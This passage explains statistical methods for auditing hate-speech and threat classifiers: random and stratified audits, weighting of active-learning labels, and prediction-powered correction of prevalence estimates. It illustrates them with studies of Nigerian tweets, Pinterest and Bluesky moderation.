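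Under Carlson and Dell's ideal rule, a document's chance of being labelled is proportional to the square root of its expected squared prediction error. In the first case, a high-scoring message should be about 12 times as likely to be labelled as a low-scoring one, and in the second only about twice as likely. The builder can't know which case applies before the audit. Carlson and Dell suggest stand-ins for the expected error, such as the classifier's own uncertainty or how close a text is in meaning to a description of the class. Closeness in meaning is probably safer here, since a classifier may label a veiled threat harmless with high confidence.

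### Why the sample must include unmatched messages

If people had read only matched messages that the classifier passed, they could have found at most 200 of the 5,600 missed threats. The audit also covers unmatched messages, so the builder can use it to estimate m, the share of threats that contain a trigger word, for the first time. People have already read all the matched messages and found 4,000 threats out of an estimated total of 9,856, so m is about 41% (interval 28% to 56%). If 600 of the 4,400 threats that the classifier caught were unmatched, its recall on unmatched threats is about 10% (interval 6% to 19%).

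A sample of only unmatched messages would not be representative either. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026) re-examined a pool of 2,000 texts used to test systems that detect expressions of grievance. Half the texts had high scores on a word list (at least 0.30), and the other half were supposedly random. But none of the texts in the second half scored above 0.05, and 985 of the 1,000 scored exactly zero. Annotators labeled some of these low-scoring texts as grievances in all five languages, so the word list had probably missed some, but the pool couldn't show how common such texts were in the whole collection.

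### Why the audit must stay separate from the training data

A builder who has paid for thousands of active-learning labels may want to reuse them as a test set. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes two problems with this. Active learning deliberately over-samples unusual documents, so the labelled set does not match the population. Weighting can remove this statistical bias. The classifier has also been fitted to those documents, so it scores better on them than on new ones. This overfitting bias remains even if the weights are perfect.

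The builder can reasonably add the 11 threats from the audit to the training data, since they show what the classifier misses, but then needs a fresh random sample to audit the retrained classifier. The builder also needs a fresh sample after comparing many classifiers on one audit and keeping the best, because that classifier may have done well on those messages by luck.

### Weighting labels chosen by active learning

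Active-learning labels can still help to estimate how common threats are in the pool, provided that the selection rule draws documents at random with known probabilities. Suppose that it draws one document at a time. Let q be the chance it gave to the document it drew, and let y be 1 if that document is a threat and 0 if not. Each draw gives an estimate of the total number of threats in the pool:

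threats labelled before this draw + y / q.

Each remaining threat has a chance q of being drawn and counts as 1/q if it is, so it contributes 1 on average. This makes the estimate right on average, even if retraining the classifier between draws changes the probabilities. Averaging the estimates from all the draws reduces the noise.

Ordinary least-confidence selection doesn't qualify, because it involves no randomness. The builder would have to draw documents at random instead, favouring those with scores near 0.5 but giving every document some chance of being selected.

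The weights become unstable when a message's chance of being drawn is very small. With 2,000 equal-probability draws from 992,000 messages, each threat found adds about 496 to the estimate. If a veiled threat had only a hundredth of the usual chance and happened to be drawn, it would add 49,600, nearly five times the number of threats in the whole collection. Most samples would contain no such threat and give estimates that are far too low, even though the method would be correct on average over many samples.

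*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) showed how to remove the bias with only small changes to existing selection rules. It also found that removing the bias from training is not always worthwhile, because it can harm simple models such as linear regression but help neural networks generalise. A builder might therefore weight the labels when estimating a total and leave them unweighted when training.

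### A daily audit at Pinterest

Pinterest has used this kind of weighting in daily audits for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

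number of views × (risk score + ε),

where the risk score comes from existing safety models. The small constant ε ensures that no item with views has a chance of zero. New items without a score get a typical one, so they stay in the sample too. Weighting each item by one over its chance of selection then removes the effect of the risk scores. If the scores become less accurate, the intervals widen but the estimate stays unbiased.

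To detect unstable weights, Dobi and colleagues monitor the effective sample size,

(Σa)² / Σa²,

where a is the weight of each labelled item. Equal weights give the actual number of labels. The stratified audit above has 400 labels with a weight of 125 and 1,600 with a weight of 589, which gives an effective size of about 1,755. In the favourable case, that audit was nevertheless more precise than 2,000 equally weighted labels. The measure is a useful warning about uneven weights, but it doesn't show how precise an estimate for a rare class will be.

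A language model labels the sampled items, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. This makes much larger samples affordable, but small error rates matter a great deal for a rare class. If the model has a recall of r and wrongly flags a share f of harmless items, a true prevalence of θ appears as

rθ + f(1 − θ).

If 0.1% of items are violations and 0.1% of harmless items are wrongly flagged, about half of the apparent violations are false. In the audit of 2,000 messages, that error rate would add about two false threats. Dobi and colleagues can correct for this by estimating r and f from human labels.

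For keyword-matching bias, the larger risk is probably low recall on veiled threats. If the language model misses the same veiled threats as the classifier, the audit will not count them, and a single average for r may hide the problem. People should at least check a random sample of the messages that the model labels harmless.

### Detectors tested on ordinary posts

Several research teams have tested hate speech detectors on random posts. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, labelled 30,000 random Nigerian tweets and found only 49 hateful ones. They had built their training set with a keyword search, followed by 25 rounds of active learning. In each round, they labelled 100 tweets drawn from the highest-scoring 10%. The table shows how often the hateful tweets from each source contained none of the search keywords.

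| How the hateful tweets were found | Share with no search keyword |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 7.5% |
| Active learning | 72.5% |
| Random sample | 93.8% |

The random sample gives a direct estimate of about 6% for m with this keyword list. Active learning brought the training data much closer to the true mix. The researchers then cut the keyword and active-learning sets to the same size and class balance. On the random tweets, models trained on the active-learning set were consistently better at ranking hateful tweets above the rest. The keywords missed nearly all the hateful tweets in that sample, so much of the gain must have come from those tweets. This is some of the best evidence that active learning can correct keyword-matching bias, though it depends on 49 tweets.

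Tonneau, the lead author of both studies, repeated the exercise on a larger scale with Liu and other colleagues. For *HateDay* (2024), they labelled 240,000 random tweets from a single day, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries. In both studies, average precision was much lower on random tweets than on the usual test data.

| Study | Test data | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| NaijaHate | Tweets kept out of training | 74% |
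| NaijaHate | Random tweets | 21% |
| HateDay | HateCheck | 87% |
| HateDay | Academic datasets | 40% |
| HateDay | Random tweets | 9% |

The rarity of hateful tweets lowers precision on its own, so the whole gap should not be attributed to biased training data. A classifier that catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 2% of the others has a precision of 94% if 30% of the tweets are hateful, roughly as in the Nigerian training data, but only 6% if 0.16% are hateful, as in the random tweets. The Nigerian study mentions rarity as a possible reason for the gap. Comparing recall at the same false-alarm rate would separate the two effects better.

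Other results do point to missing kinds of hate. In the Nigerian study, moderators who read the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would see 60% of the hate, but reading ten times as many would raise this only to 76%. The remaining quarter was in the lowest-scoring 90% of tweets, which a review of top-scoring tweets would hardly ever reach. In most languages and countries in the larger study, detectors disproportionately missed hate aimed at political groups and at people because of their gender. Detectors did better where the groups targeted in academic datasets resembled those targeted in the random tweets (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data made no significant difference. That fits with omitted subgroups, but the study compared only 12 languages and countries, and the Kenyan sample contained just 31 hateful tweets.

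In the 2026 study of 540,000 tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best conventional classifier for each language scored highest. Human reviewers could therefore find much of the hate by starting with the highest-scoring tweets, but the other half was spread over the remaining 96.8%.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found a similar pattern in a moderation system in use. The audit covered 1,000 posts that the social network Bluesky had flagged and 1,000 random posts. Precision was 84%, so someone who read only the flagged posts would have thought the system worked well, but recall was only 22%. A recall of 22.2% would fit 6 flagged posts out of 27 unsafe ones, in which case the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 42%.

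*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) also used 1,000 random Bluesky posts, and added the 1,000 unflagged posts most similar in meaning to flagged ones. The second set is an efficient place to look for missed harm, but it cannot replace the random set because it leaves out any harm that doesn't resemble what the system already catches.

### Correcting a total with the classifier's predictions

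Researchers often want a total, such as the share of messages that are threats, rather than a decision about each message. In the example, counting the flagged messages gives 0.8%, while the true share is 1%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to correct such estimates with a random sample of labels. For an average, the formula is

average prediction over all documents + average of (label − prediction) over the labelled sample.

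A prediction is 1 for a flagged message and 0 for any other. In a random sample of 2,000 messages from the whole million, people would find about 11 threats that the classifier missed and about 7 harmless messages that it flagged. The correction is (11 − 7)/2,000, or 0.2 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 0.8% to 1%.

This method gives a valid interval even when the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier adds little precision. In this example, the margin of error is 0.42 percentage points, compared with 0.44 if the builder used only the labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies every prediction by a tunable number λ. The best value here is about 0.54, which reduces the margin to 0.38. The 2,000 labels then give the same precision as about 2,600 labels used without predictions.

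Design-based supervised learning, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), applies a similar correction to each document. If π is the document's chance of being labelled, its corrected value is

prediction + (label − prediction) / π

if people labelled it, and simply the prediction if they did not. A missed threat that had a 1 in 496 chance of being labelled gets a value of 496. A false alarm that had a 1 in 4 chance gets −3. These values make no sense for single messages, but their average is correct. The correction applies with probability π and is divided by π, so each document's expected value is its prediction plus the full error, which equals its true label. Researchers can also use the corrected values as the outcome in a regression.

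In a comparison of these methods, Carlson and Dell note that the original prediction-powered approach gives every document the same chance of being labelled, while design-based supervised learning allows different chances. Design-based supervised learning is better suited to rare classes because it can use a stratified audit.

The 2023 paper found little bias across 18 classification tasks, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. In one analysis in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), human labels gave a negative relationship between two variables. Uncorrected labels from each of ten language models gave a positive one, and eight of these results were statistically significant. After correction, every model's estimate closely matched the one from human labels.

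Carlson and Dell show that even a keyword classifier can be a good enough starting point. They estimated the share of articles about politics in a fully labeled collection of historical newspaper articles. Estimates corrected with labels for only 5% of the articles stayed close to the true share, although a neural classifier gave narrower intervals. Carlson and Dell chose politics because it was common, so a similar test on a rare class would need a larger or better-targeted sample.

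### Why every document needs a known chance of being labelled

Both methods learn about the classifier's errors only from labelled documents. Suppose the builder labels only matched messages and applies the correction to the whole million. Of the 10,000 matched messages, 4,000 are threats and the classifier flags 4,100, so the average error is −1%. The corrected share of threats is then 0.8% − 1%, or −0.2%, which is impossible. The classifier flags slightly too many matched messages but misses 5,400 threats among the unmatched ones. Because π is zero for every unmatched message, those misses can never enter the correction.

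The builder must also know each message's chance of being labelled. Suppose the plan gives each message a 1 in 100 chance, but labellers skip half of the messages they find hard to judge. The real chance for a hard message is then 1 in 200, and the correction for such messages is only half as large as it should be. Carlson and Dell warn against such skipping, and the skipped messages are likely to include veiled threats. A builder who inherits labels without records of how the messages were chosen can sometimes estimate the chances, but this requires stronger assumptions.

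### A corrected total does not improve the classifier

If the corrected total is 10,000 threats, the builder knows that the classifier misses more than half of them, but not which ones. "Nice bicycle. It would be a pity if the brakes failed" still passes the filter. That may not matter to a researcher who only wants to know how common threats are, but a messaging service has to decide what to do about each message, so it needs a better classifier.

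Silcock and Löwe describe the two tasks as complementary. A more accurate classifier makes a corrected total more precise for the same number of labels. An audit can also improve the classifier indirectly, because the threats it finds may contain wording that the builder can search for or use as a new starting point for active learning. But both tasks use the same labelling budget. Two thousand random labels produce only about 11 missed threats to learn from. Active learning could find many more with the same number of labels, but those labels would not give a reliable estimate of how many remain.
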